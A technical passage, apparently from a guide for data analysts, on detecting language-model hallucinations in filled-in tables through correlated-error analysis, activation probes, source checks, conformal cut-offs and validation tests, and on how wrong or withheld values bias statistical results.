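If two models each have a 10% error rate and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong 1% of the time. Using classifiers that read the models' internal states, Gorbett and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.36 for pairs from the same model family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. At those correlations, the formula gives shared error rates of 4.2% and 3.3%. The measured share of false claims that both classifiers accepted was only slightly lower for different families than for the same family (8.9% versus 9.8%), and with another type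 of classifier it was higher (8.9% versus 8.4%). In the formula, replacing one model with another whose error rate is 5% would lower the shared error rate from 4.2% to 2.9%, even with the correlation still at 0.36. A more accurate second model can therefore reduce shared errors more than one from a different family.

But *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accurate models tend to share more of their errors, as do models from the same developer or with the same base architecture. Choosing models that behave differently helps somewhat. In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), sets of models chosen for diversity gave fewer wrong majority answers than equally capable sets on all ten benchmarks. The largest reduction was 4.3 per 100 questions, on the very difficult Humanity's Last Exam. On that benchmark, the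 diverse sets also gave 1.2 fewer correct majority answers per 100 questions and left 5.5 more without a majority, which many analysts would accept in exchange for fewer wrong answers.

A vote among several models can't produce a correct answer that none of them gives. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that a vote can't be right more often than 1 − β, where β is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. For 67 models from 21 providers, β was 5.2% on open-ended mathematics, more than twice what the correlations between pairs of models predicted. On graduate-level science questions without answer options, it was 12.7%. For unpublished figures like Dunley's, it would be close to 100%, apart from lucky guesses. Adding models can still help detect these guesses, because the models' answers can disagree.

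Even that disagreement may not appear if all the models receive the same table. The three known rates in the district table average 84%, so several models could independently answer 84% for Dunley by averaging them, and their agreement would not be evidence of Dunley's actual rate. An analyst could test for this by lowering the three known rates by ten points in a copy of the table and asking again. If the answers for Dunley also fall by about ten points, the models are estimating from the other rows.

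## Detecting guesses from internal states and from source documents

A model's activations can sometimes expose a wrong figure that repeated questions miss because the model gives the same answer every time. The activations may differ between recall and guessing even when the text looks the same. A source document, if one exists, gives more direct evidence.

### Building a probe

A probe is a small classifier that estimates from a model's activations whether an answer is wrong. An analyst with an open model could build one for vaccination rates like this:

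1. Ask the model for several thousand rates that official reports already give.
2. Label each answer right or wrong by comparing it with the report.
3. Run each question and answer through the model, and record the activations at one layer for the last token of the figure.
4. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the labels from the activations.
5. Record the same activations for each new answer and compute its score.

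For activations h, the score is

p = σ(w · h + b),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Fitting chooses the weights w and the constant b so that wrong answers score high. If w · h + b comes to 1.5 for Dunley's 84%, the estimated chance of an error is 0.82.

A simple classifier is usually enough. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (Lee, Seo and Lim, 2026) found that wrong answers differ from right ones mostly by a shift in a single direction. Logistic regression reached an AUROC of 0.952 and did at least as well as twelve more elaborate designs.

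In *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026), probes scored 0.904 to 1.000 on right and wrong answers supplied by the benchmarks, while methods based on repeated sampling scored at most 0.541. Sampling measures how unsure the model is about a question, which is the same for both answers in a pair. Probe scores this high come from paired tests, which are easier than real use because the probe only has to tell a right answer from a wrong one that the model might never have written itself.

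### Invented names, dates and citations

Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, tested probes on text that models wrote. They asked five open models for long, detailed answers about people, court cases, scientific topics and publications. Claude 4 Sonnet then searched the web for each name, date, citation or other entity in the answers and labelled it "supported", "not supported" or "insufficient information". The researchers counted the last two as hallucinated.

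A human annotator agreed with 84% of a sample of 50 labels. In a separate test, the labelling system found 81% of 904 planted errors and wrongly flagged 16% of the unchanged entities. These mistakes affect both the probe's training and its reported scores. The rule for "insufficient information" is a particular problem in unfamiliar domains, because it trains the probe to treat a true fact as hallucinated if the web search finds no mention of it.

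The probe scores every token as the model writes, and an entity's score is the highest among its tokens. This helps with a phrase such as "born in 2002", where only the last digits may be wrong. A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additional weights inside the model. This training can change what the model writes, so the researchers added a penalty to limit the change. The table shows AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B. The medical and mathematics questions were not in the training data.

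| | Semantic entropy | Simple probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 |

On long answers, the LoRA probe caught about 70% of the hallucinated entities at a threshold that also flagged 10% of the supported ones. If 100 of 1,000 entities are hallucinated, it flags about 70 of them along with 90 supported ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this too unreliable for production use. They also tried stopping the model and writing "I don't know" whenever a token's score passed a limit. Reducing hallucination meaningfully this way also eliminated about half of the correct answers.

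The probes' focus on entities also limits their use for tables. Dunley exists and 84% is an ordinary rate, so the error is in attributing that rate to Dunley. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't target such errors, though the mathematics scores suggest that the probes detect more than invented names.

### Moving a probe between models

Obeso and colleagues also used each probe to check text from the other four models. AUROC was usually within 0.02 to 0.04 of its score on text from the probe's own model. *CHORD* (2026) seems to contradict this, since detectors trained on one of three 8-billion-parameter models had near-random accuracy on the other two.

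Obeso and colleagues kept each probe on its original model and had that model process the other models' text, whereas the *CHORD* experiment applied a classifier fitted to one model's activations directly to another's. A position in one model's list of activations doesn't correspond to the same position in another's, so the classifier's weights were useless on the second model.

An analyst can therefore check answers from a closed model, whose activations are unavailable, by running them through an open model with a probe. But all the probes did worse on text from larger models, perhaps because the smaller model contains too little information to check it. If the open model's training data didn't mention Dunley, the probe is unlikely to flag a wrong rate for it.

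### Confident errors from misleading context

A misleading document can make a model more confident in a wrong answer. Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026), in *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, gave three open models the same questions with no passage, with a correct passage, and with a passage that GPT-4.1 mini had rewritten to include a plausible error. They sampled 15 answers per question in each condition. Most answers were right with the correct passage and wrong with the misleading one.

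The researchers measured uncertainty from the token scores before softmax:

EU = K / Σ_k (a_k + 1),

where a_1 to a_K are the K highest scores. High scores count as evidence, so they lower the uncertainty. In the paper's example, Qwen2.5-7B names Joe Biden when asked who is president of the United States. When a passage states that "Oliver Trump" won the 2024 election, it gives that invented name. With the five scores printed for each case, EU is 5/112 = 0.045 without the passage and 5/150 = 0.033 with it. The model is more certain of the invented name than of the outdated one.

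The same happened more widely. The researchers picked out questions that a model usually answered correctly without the misleading passage but usually got wrong with it. The model's uncertainty on these questions stayed low or fell when the passage was added, although it should have risen.

Zhou and colleagues then built a probe that averages the activations of tokens selected by their uncertainty. It beat all three uncertainty scores in six of nine combinations of model and question set. For example, on questions that invite common misconceptions, it scored 0.76 for Qwen2.5-7B, against 0.64 for the best uncertainty score. A simpler probe that used only the last token did better in four of the nine combinations, so selecting tokens by uncertainty added little.

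However, the researchers ran this comparison on questions without added passages. It shows that activations contain information that uncertainty scores miss, but it doesn't show that the probe catches the confident errors caused by misleading documents.

### Checking claims against a source

Comparing the answer with the document detects those errors more directly. A program splits the answer into separate claims, finds the most relevant passage for each one, and tests whether the passage entails the claim, meaning that if the passage is true, the claim must be too.

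Suppose a model writes, "Corran vaccinated 86% of its children, the highest rate in the North." Corran's report gives 3,440 vaccinated children out of 4,000, which entails the 86% figure. The report contains nothing about other districts, so it doesn't entail the claim that Corran's rate was the highest. That claim is false because Arden reached 91%, but checking only the 86% figure would have missed the error.

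Long texts take a lot of work to check this way. Obeso and colleagues point out that one sentence can contain tens of claims, each needing several searches and model calls. Tables are easier to check because each cell's row, column and value already form one claim.

The entailment test can be unreliable, though. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) tested MiniCheck, a model built for this purpose, on 2,700 responses from RAGTruth and found an AUROC of only 0.663. RAGTruth is a collection of answers, summaries and texts written from structured data, in which people have marked the unsupported passages.

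Rathmayr and colleagues got better results from the activations of a second model, which they call the observer, that processes the source, the question and the finished response but generates no text. Their method averages the observer's activations at a middle layer over the response's tokens, reduces the average to 512 numbers, and applies logistic regression. Since the observer needs only text, the method also works on responses from closed models.

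These grounding probes, trained on 15,090 labelled responses, had AUROCs between 0.879 and 0.894 with four observers. Asking the same observers directly whether the response contained anything unsupported gave AUROCs of only 0.418 to 0.728, although the researchers tried just one prompt. Averaging the best probe's score with the score from a detector that marks unsupported words raised AUROC to 0.924.

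The probes did not depend much on which model had written the response. Leaving one of the six writing models out of the training data changed the probes' AUROC by about 0.02 at most. But all six models date from 2023, and the best probe scored only 0.811 on responses from GPT-4, just 9% of which had unsupported content, so newer models may be harder to check. Rathmayr and colleagues tested only English and make no claims about medicine, law or finance.

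A source check cannot show whether an unpublished figure is right. For Dunley, it returns "unsupported" whether the model gives 52% or 84%. In a column meant for the best available figures, it would therefore remove values the model recalled correctly along with its guesses. It also passes any figure that matches a misprint in the source.

### Detectors outside their training data

Analysts most need a detector in unfamiliar domains, where they have few known answers to train it on. They would have to use one trained on other data, and it may not work in the new domain.

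In *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025) trained or tuned five detectors on RAGTruth, using the activations of Llama 2 7B. The detectors scored 0.70 to 0.80 on other RAGTruth responses, but only 0.48 to 0.55 on SQuAD, the reading-comprehension questions that van Buuren used.

Much of the original score came from recognising the type of task. Llama 2 7B hallucinated in 86% of the texts it wrote from structured data but in only about half of its answers and summaries. A rule that flagged every text written from structured data and nothing else scored 0.71, about the same as several published detectors. A probe could identify this task perfectly, probably because the task's prompts contain JSON data. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (2026) warns of the same problem in research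 on reasoning, where the examples of each type of reasoning usually come from a different dataset.

Grounding probes are also trained on RAGTruth, but task type explains less of their performance. The best probe averaged 0.859 within the three tasks, compared with 0.894 when all responses were pooled. Without retraining, the four probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 on question answering from another benchmark, HaluEval. They scored 0.643 to 0.704 on its summaries, even though their training data included summaries.

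Earlier research found that fewer than 0.1% of the neurons in certain layers could predict hallucination on general-knowledge questions. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) tested whether neurons identified using one subject also predict hallucination in others. They trained classifiers on each of six subjects to find such neurons in five small models, then tested each classifier on all six subjects. The average AUROC was 0.783 on the subject used for training and 0.563 on the others. A classifier trained on computer code scored 0.210 on moral questions, which means it usually rated right answers as more likely to be hallucinated than wrong ones.

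Vaddi and Vaddi conclude that different kinds of knowledge involve different neurons. But the tasks differed as much as the subjects did, since the general questions ask for facts, the financial ones for the sentiment of a sentence, and the code ones for security flaws. A misjudged sentiment counts as hallucination here, although it isn't an invented fact. Transfer was best between law and science, at about 0.7 in both directions. Vaddi and Vaddi suggest this is because both involve structured reasoning, but both are also multiple-choice tests, which could explain the result equally well.

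### Why other detectors transferred better

Several studies report better transfer, and most of them changed less between training and testing. Shelmanov, Fadeeva and colleagues (2025), in *A Head to Predict and a Head to Question*, trained a small network called an uncertainty head on claims from biographies and tested it on seven other topics, such as cities, films and historical events. They report PR-AUC, which summarises the share of flagged claims that are wrong as the detector flags more of them. For random flagging, PR-AUC equals the share of all claims that are wrong.

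On the new topics, the uncertainty head scored between 0.34 and 0.56, compared with 0.10 to 0.26 for random flags and 0.17 to 0.38 for the best untrained method. It also beat the untrained methods in Russian, Chinese and German, although it was trained only on English.

The uncertainty head's inputs partly explain this. It uses token probabilities and attention weights, and the latter measure how strongly each token draws on the few tokens before it. Versions that used activations scored lower and overfitted sooner. In MBZUAI's *Truth from uncertainty* (2025), Shelmanov says that an activation-based detector "tends to memorize which topics it handles well and which it doesn't".

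The similarity of the tests probably mattered too. Every prompt asked for a text about a fairly famous person, place or thing, and GPT-4o labelled the claims the same way each time. SAPLMA, a 2023 activation probe, also did much better than random flagging on all seven topics. In the study by Dubanowska and colleagues, the same method scored only 0.55 when both the dataset and the task changed. Neither result shows how a detector trained on famous cities would do on obscure districts.

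Detectors can also lose accuracy on a new subject when the format stays similar. *When Answers Stray from Questions* (2026) trained detectors on three sets of general questions and tested them on biomedical ones. Probes on the answer's activations lost much of their accuracy. A method that separates the answer's representation from the question's did better, beating SAPLMA by 10 to 21 points on all four models. *TriLens* (2026), which measures entropy at each layer, scored 0.907 on the benchmark used for training and 0.848 on others. Some designs transfer better than others, at least between sets of questions.

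Another approach avoids training altogether. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026), in *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, measure how far the model's final activations z would have to move before a different token became the most probable. For the top token t and an alternative c, the distance is

D = |(w_t − w_c) · z + (b_t − b_c)| / ‖w_t − w_c‖,

where the weights w and constants b are the ones the model uses to compute each token's score. A short distance means that a small change would have produced another token. The method averages such distances over the alternatives and over the tokens of the answer.

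This score and a related one reached an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78 on reasoning questions, compared with 0.62 to 0.73 for a standard measure based on token probabilities. These geometric scores have no training data to overfit, but they measure uncertainty, so a confident error can still get a good score. Their advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long, as in most table cells.

A detector that ranks answers well on new data may still need a new cut-off. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of the scientific answers were hallucinated, compared with 2.5% of the commonsense ones. Cut-offs chosen on the scientific answers gave an F1 of 0.06 on the commonsense ones, barely above the 0.05 that flagging every answer would have given.

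For an analyst's own table, a modest set of labelled examples in the right format is probably more useful than a large general one. Rathmayr and colleagues trained probes on at least 100,000 question-and-answer pairs without source documents, and these probes reached an AUROC of only 0.642 to 0.723 on RAGTruth, far below the result from training on 15,090 labelled RAGTruth responses. Other differences in training explain only part of the gap.

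### Which errors each method can detect

The cause of an error also affects which detector can find it. Tong and colleagues divide errors into four types:

- With missing knowledge, as with Dunley's rate, the model's uncertainty or activations may reveal the error.
- With wrong knowledge, which the model repeats confidently, comparison with a source is the most direct check.
- With context distraction, the model knows the answer but a detail in the prompt pulls it towards another. Asked to choose between two musicians, a model picked Eric Clapton, probably because one clue mentioned Warner Bros. Records, although another clue ruled him out. Removing words from the prompt can expose this.
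- With unstable inference, the reasoning goes differently on each attempt, so repeated answers disagree.

Tong and colleagues developed a perturbation method to detect distraction. It removes the most influential keyword and measures how the model's preference between two candidate answers changes, then repeats this with the remaining keywords. If a misleading keyword caused an error, removing it often leads the model to the right answer, whereas removing the main clue to an answer that was already right tends to leave the model without a clear preference.

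The table gives the best AUROC for Llama 3.1 8B in each family of methods. In the questions about scientists, the model must choose between two people, and the first column covers only those questions for which the model has the necessary facts.

| | Scientists, facts known | Scientists, all | Trivia | Mathematics | Reading with calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.92 |
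| Activations | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Uncertainty | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| Source check | 0.93 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

Source checks worked best for the scientists, where the checker received their full profiles, and were little better than chance in mathematics. When the model knew the facts, distraction caused 57% of the errors about scientists, and perturbation detected errors almost as well as the source check without using the profiles. Uncertainty was most useful in mathematics, where a fifth of the errors came from unstable inference.

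The trivia results fit the theory less well. Most of those errors came from wrong or missing knowledge and only 11% from distraction, yet perturbation had the highest score. Tong and colleagues report AUROC for whole question sets, not for each type of error, so the match between error types and detectors is partly inferred. Perturbation transferred well from scientists to athletes, musicians and buildings (0.93), but those questions had the same two-candidate format. A blank cell has no candidates, so another model would have to propose an alternative figure.

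The hardest errors to catch are wrong figures that a model gives with high confidence when nobody has published the correct ones, such as the share of Arden's clinics with a working refrigerator. There is no published source to check the figure against, and the model's repeated answers and internal states may both look the same as they do when it is right. The analyst would have to get the correct figure from the district itself.

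## Deciding which values to accept, and testing on one's own data

Repeated answers, probes and source checks can each give a value a score, but the analyst has to decide whether to keep the value or leave the cell blank. The usual rule is to accept a value if its score reaches a cut-off. The share of values that pass is the answer rate. A higher cut-off usually lowers the error rate among accepted values, but it also lowers the answer rate.

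### Choosing a cut-off

The analyst first needs some records with known true values. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) sets out the standard rule, which takes the lowest cut-off that meets a target accuracy:

τ = min{t : accuracy among records with s(x) ≥ t is at least the target},

where s(x) is the score of record x. Suppose an analyst has checked 200 vaccination rates. A cut-off of 0.5 accepts 150 of them, including 15 wrong ones, and a cut-off of 0.8 accepts 100, including 4 wrong ones. If the target is 95% accuracy, the analyst has to use 0.8 and leave half the cells blank.

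Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, measured this trade-off on 10,705 questions, nearly all of which came with a passage containing the answer. Gemma 2 2B got 81% of them right. The table shows the answer rate that each confidence score allowed at three accuracy targets.

| | 90% right | 95% right | 97% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the model's activations | 86% | 62% | 38% |
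| Classifier that sees only the text | 73% | 23% | 5% |
| Token probability | 72% | 15% | 8% |
| Stated confidence | 0% | 0% | 0% |

At the 95% target, the probe sent 38% of the answers to a human reviewer, and 43% of those were wrong, so the reviewer's time was well used. The text classifier and token probability had the same AUROC, 0.80, but different answer rates at the strict targets. This can happen because AUROC summarises the ranking of all the answers, while a strict target depends only on the highest-scoring ones. Stated confidence took only eight different values, and none of them, used as a cut-off, achieved even 90% accuracy.

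A cut-off can also work less well on new records than on the checked records used to choose it. Alves and Vermeersch chose cut-offs to reach 97% accuracy on nine-tenths of the data, but one text classifier reached only 94.2% on the remaining tenth.

### What conformal methods guarantee

Conformal methods add a margin for this problem. Their guarantee holds for any model and any score, although a poor score leads to many blanks. Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention*, used one to decide when a model should abstain. For a table, it works like this:

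1. Collect n records with known true values, called the calibration set.
2. Have the model fill each one, compute its score, and mark it right or wrong.
3. For each possible cut-off, count the wrong values that it would accept, k.
4. Choose the lowest cut-off for which (k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α, where α is the error limit.
5. Apply that cut-off to the new records.

With 500 calibration records and a limit of 5%, the cut-off may accept at most 24 wrong values, since 25/501 is just under 0.05.

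The guarantee is that a new record has at most a 5% chance of receiving a wrong value that passes the cut-off. This is an average over all the calibration sets the analyst might have drawn, so the chance can be higher than 5% with a particular set. The 5% is a share of all records, including those left blank. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) distinguishes this from the error rate among released answers, which matters more to someone using the table. If values for only 200 of the 500 records pass the cut-off and 24 of them are wrong, the error rate is 4.8% across all records but 12% among accepted values.

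To limit that rate instead, an analyst can put an upper confidence bound on it. With 4 errors among 200 accepted values, the 95% bound is about 4.5%, which meets a 5% limit, but with 5 errors it is about 5.2%, which doesn't. Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, tested such a rule on school science questions with a 10% limit. The error rate should have exceeded the limit in at most 5% of trials, but exceeded it in 9% to 11%. Salem and colleagues attribute this to the small calibration set. Their procedure also tries 100 cut-offs without correcting for the number of attempts, which makes a bad cut-off more likely to pass by luck.

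A related method removes individual claims from a longer answer. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split each of n calibration answers into claims and scored the claims. For each answer, they found the lowest cut-off such that it and every stricter cut-off left only true claims. They sorted these cut-offs from lowest to highest and took the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, which is the 90th of 99 when α is 0.1. When that cut-off is applied to a new answer, the remaining claims are all true with at least 90% probability. With GPT-4, the method raised the share of fully correct biographies from 30% to 80% while keeping most of the claims.

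Applied to a table, the method would blank the doubtful fields of a record and keep the rest. But a record with every field blank also counts as correct. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that strict targets often left empty or uninformative answers. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) describes a newer method that builds the cut-off into generation and retains more useful content than filtering afterwards.

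All these guarantees assume exchangeability, meaning that every ordering of the calibration records and the new record is equally likely. This holds for random draws from a single pool of districts, but not when an analyst chooses a cut-off using districts that published their rates and applies it to districts that didn't.

### When the new records are less familiar

Suppose an analyst tunes a cut-off on well-documented districts, where 2% of accepted values are wrong. At the same cut-off, 25% of accepted values for poorly documented districts are wrong. If a fifth of the accepted values come from poorly documented districts, the overall error rate is

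0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 25% = 6.6%.

A table of 1,000 accepted values would then have 16 errors among the 800 familiar values and 50 among the 200 unfamiliar ones. The overall error rate of 6.6% does not show that about three-quarters of the errors are in the unfamiliar fifth of the table.

Measured gaps can be as large. In *Auditing System-1 Models on Biosecurity-Relevant Benchmarks* (2026), answers with a confidence of at least 0.9 were wrong 3.9% of the time on one dataset, 7.5% on another and 38% on a third, though the third figure comes from only 21 answers. Alves and Vermeersch applied their probe to six new question sets with the cut-off fixed at 0.5, and accuracy among accepted answers fell from 95% to 88%. Even a cut-off chosen on the new questions let the model answer only 21% of them at the 95% target, down from 62%. No other score let it answer more than 0.4%. Part of the drop occurred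 because the model got only 65% of the new questions right.

A change in the mix of records can push the error rate above the chosen limit. Salem and colleagues calibrated a cut-off on equal numbers of easy, medium and hard questions, then tested it on a set in which half were hard. For Qwen3-4B, a small open model, the error rate exceeded the 10% limit in 47% of trials. Defining difficulty by the model's own confidence could have exaggerated the problem, but the figure was still 31% when they used another model's scores instead. Separate cut-offs for each difficulty level reduced these figures to 0% and 2%.

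Separate cut-offs need labelled examples from every group, and they can leave many more blanks. The full method of Salem and colleagues, which also accounts for testing several groups at once, lowered Qwen3-4B's answer rate from 85% to 48% on the original mix. The cut-off also needs to be recalibrated when the prompt changes. When they switched to a prompt that asked for reasoning, the error rate under the old cut-off was 20%.

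Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, tried to adapt the calibration without new labels. They used a conformal method that returns a set of answer options that should contain the right one 90% of the time. They calibrated it on one academic subject and tested it on another, for 272 pairs of subjects and 16 older open models. For several models, the standard method missed the 90% target on more than half of pairs.

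To address this, they train a classifier to distinguish the old questions from the new ones, then give more weight to the old questions that resemble the new. This raised the median for every model, although some pairs still fell short. Their theorem shows why a gap can remain. The weights correct for a change in the mix of questions, but not for a change in what a given score indicates. For example, if a score of 0.9 usually indicates a recalled figure for Arden but a guess for Dunley, reweighting the well-documented districts can't correct for that difference.

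An analyst may also want a minimum answer rate, since a method can meet any error limit by withholding nearly everything. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, prove that when it is unknown how the records have changed, no method can reliably certify both limits in every case where both are achievable, however much data it has. Their practical method assumes that only the proportions of predefined groups have changed. It certified 8 of 1,024 simulated settings, compared with 583 when the exact change was known, and it did not certify a move from Wikipedia questions to news questions.

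A modest number of fresh labels is more useful. Salem and colleagues moved Llama 3.1 8B from a general exam to the science questions, where the old calibration gave an answer rate of 29%. When they calibrated only on labelled science questions, 25 were too few to accept any answers, but 100 raised the rate to 56% and 500 to 70%. Adding the old questions to those 500 lowered it to 42%. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) also concludes that calibration needs labels from the data on which people will use the system. Its cut-offs for a 90% target reached 78% when moved from one fact-checking dataset to another, and 94% in reverse.

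### Four tests before trusting filled values

In the hidden-cell test, the analyst removes some known values, has the model fill them, and compares its errors with those of a simple baseline, such as the provincial average or MICE. The test shows whether the model improves on the baseline, and it catches wrong values that the model repeats confidently. Small differences are weak evidence that one method is better. Suppose the model is close enough on 40 of 60 hidden cells and the baseline on 36. If only the model was close enough on 10 cells and only the baseline on 6, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 45% of the time.

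The hidden cells should follow the pattern of the real blanks as closely as possible. Gemini 3.0 Flash's average error on public tables nearly doubled when Mangussi and colleagues hid high values more often than low ones instead of hiding cells at random. Even a careful test can overstate the model's accuracy, because the known rates come from districts that report, and the model may have seen those figures in training.

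The renaming test repeats the hidden-cell test on disguised copies of the table, like those of Bordt and colleagues. The analyst first replaces the district names with codes, then also disguises the column headings. If errors rise at the first step, this suggests the model was using knowledge of particular places. If they rise only at the second, this suggests it was relying on the meaning of the columns. The model may still recognize the data from the numbers, such as an exact population figure, and the test misses this unless the analyst rounds them. The test also can't show which values the model recalled correctly.

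In the planted-item test, the analyst adds invented districts to the table and counts how many the model fills in. The analyst can create the names as Jung and Gonen did for PhantomBench, by joining a common name pattern to a rarer word and searching for the result in several capitalisations. Two people judged the invented entities in PhantomBench to be as plausible as rare real ones but less specific, which might make them easier for a model to reject.

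Planting fake districts in the data doesn't show how often the model invents an obscure figure for a well-known place. Adding a made-up column, such as scores from a clinic survey that nobody carried out, might show this. The analyst has to delete all the planted items before the analysis.

The withheld-context test sends the same request with and without the source document. For questions with known answers, van Buuren subtracts the accuracy without the passage from the accuracy with it. If the difference is near zero, the model probably didn't need the passage. If it is near one, the model probably depended on the passage. GPT-4o mini named the Denver Broncos as a Super Bowl team either way, but it gave the game's theme, "golden anniversary", only with the passage. Without it, the model offered guesses such as "Legacy Game". For 175 of the 400 questions, the model answered correctly with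 the passage and gave varying answers without it.

In an extraction task, the analyst can remove the report and run the model again. A value that stays the same may come from memory and is worth checking. But this test can't distinguish a correct reading from a misreading, such as the province's 71% entered as Dunley's rate, because both disappear without the report.

### How many cells to check

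If a share p of the accepted values is wrong, a random sample of n contains no errors with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 gives the 95% upper bound on the error rate,

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

known as the rule of three. No errors in 300 checked cells bounds the error rate at about 1%, and no errors in 60 bounds it at about 5%. The table shows how many cells a check needs if it finds a few errors.

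| Errors found | To show at most 1% wrong | At most 5% | At most 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 299 | 59 | 29 |
| 1 | 473 | 93 | 46 |
| 2 | 628 | 124 | 61 |

The analyst has to fix the sample size in advance, because checking more cells until the result looks good invalidates the bound.

Each unfamiliar group needs its own sample. If a fifth of the table is unfamiliar, a random check of 60 cells includes only about 12 from that part. Finding no errors in those 12 shows, with 95% confidence, only that the part's error rate is at most 22%. To be 95% confident about five groups at once, an analyst can test each at 99% confidence. It then takes 90 error-free cells per group, instead of 59, to show that at most 5% of the group's values are wrong.

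The checkers also have to be accurate. When Salem and colleagues flipped 10% of the calibration labels at random, Qwen3-4B's answer rate fell from 85% to 9%, because correct values marked as wrong made every cut-off look unsafe.

### What withheld values cost

Strict cut-offs leave most blanks where the model has the least information, and this can bias an analysis even if every accepted value is correct. Suppose 800 well-documented districts have an average vaccination rate of 88% and 200 poorly documented ones average 68%, so the true average is 84%. The analyst accepts 760 values from the first group and 40 from the second. All are correct, and each set has the same average as its full group. The average of the accepted values is 0.95 × 88 + 0.05 × 68 = 87%, which is 3 points too high.

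Keeping the guesses could give a better average. If the model's guesses averaged 80% for the 160 withheld values in the second group and 88% for the 40 in the first, the completed table would average 85.9%. But the table would contain many wrong rates for individual districts.

Weighting each group by its true size is better than either, because 0.8 × 88 + 0.2 × 68 gives the correct 84%. This works only if the accepted districts in each group resemble the withheld ones, which is the missing-at-random condition. Districts with good results may publish more, which would make their rates easier for a model to recall. If the 40 accepted districts in the second group averaged 74% for that reason, the weighted average would be 85.2%, which is 1.2 percentage points too high.

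## How wrong values change the results of an analysis

Blank cells can bias an average when they cluster in poorly documented districts. Wrong values in those cells can bias it too, and the analyst has less warning because the table looks complete. The effect on the analysis depends on which variable contains the errors and whether they are related to the other variables.

### Errors in the outcome

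Suppose an analyst regresses districts' vaccination rates, Y, on another characteristic, X, such as income. The slope is Cov(X, Y)/Var(X), where the covariance, Cov, measures how far two variables move together. If the table contains Y + e instead of Y, with e the error in each value, the slope becomes

Cov(X, Y + e)/Var(X) = Cov(X, Y)/Var(X) + Cov(X, e)/Var(X).

The first term is the slope that the true values would give, and the second is the bias. Errors related to X shift the estimated slope, while errors unrelated to X leave the second term close to zero and only add noise, which widens the confidence interval. The econometric paper *Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same result for labels that a model assigns to texts.

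In an invented example, true rates average 80% in 50 well-documented districts and 50% in 50 poorly documented ones. A model fills in all 100 rates and gets 90 right. The other ten districts are all poorly documented, and their true rates also average 50%, but the model returns a typical value of 75% for each. The average for the poorly documented group becomes (40 × 50 + 10 × 75)/50 = 55%, so the gap between the groups falls from 30 points to 25.

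The formula gives the same answer. If X is 1 for well-documented districts and 0 for the others, the slope equals the gap. Cov(X, e) is −1.25 and Var(X) is 0.25, so the slope shifts by −1.25/0.25 = −5.

An analyst couldn't have predicted this from the 90% accuracy. If the model had instead made five errors in each group, all 25 points too low, accuracy would still have been 90%, but the gap would have stayed at 30 points. If it had written 25% for the ten poorly documented districts, the gap would have grown to 35 points.

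Errors that average zero can still distort a comparison between groups. If the filled rates were on average 5 points too high in the poorly documented group and 5 points too low in the other, the overall average would be correct, but the gap between the groups would shrink from 30 points to 20. Errors that vary with national income can distort comparisons between richer and poorer countries in the same way.

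In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) found a similar flattening in real data. They asked four models to predict the life satisfaction of 64,000 survey respondents in 64 countries from their personal characteristics. After adjustment for those characteristics, countries' actual scores ranged from 2.1 points below the US to 1.0 above it. In the models' predictions, most countries were within half a point of the US, even though the prompts named each person's country.

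The models also exaggerated some relationships. Three of the four predicted that life satisfaction rises strongly with education, while the survey showed a modest or flat relationship once income and other factors were taken into account. The models are now old, and their answers were requested predictions rather than hallucinated values. But an analyst who used them as data would underestimate the differences between countries and overestimate those between education levels.

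### Typical values hide variation

A typical value can also do harm by reducing the variation in the data, even when it doesn't bias the average. Suppose the true rates in the 50 poorly documented districts have a standard deviation of 12 points, and the model gives the group's average, 50%, for 20 of them. If those 20 were as varied as the rest, the standard deviation falls to about 12 × √(30/50) = 9.3 points, because those 20 no longer vary.

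The average is still about right, but its 95% interval is too narrow. A program that treats all 50 values as real calculates a margin of about 2.6 points, when it should be 4.3 because only 30 of the values are real. When Holtdirk and colleagues imputed survey data with language models, the intervals were often too narrow as well.

Some extreme values also disappear. If ten of the 50 districts have rates below 40%, about four of them would be among the 20 that the model sets to 50%. A health ministry that used the table to find the districts most in need would miss those four.

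### Errors in an explanatory variable

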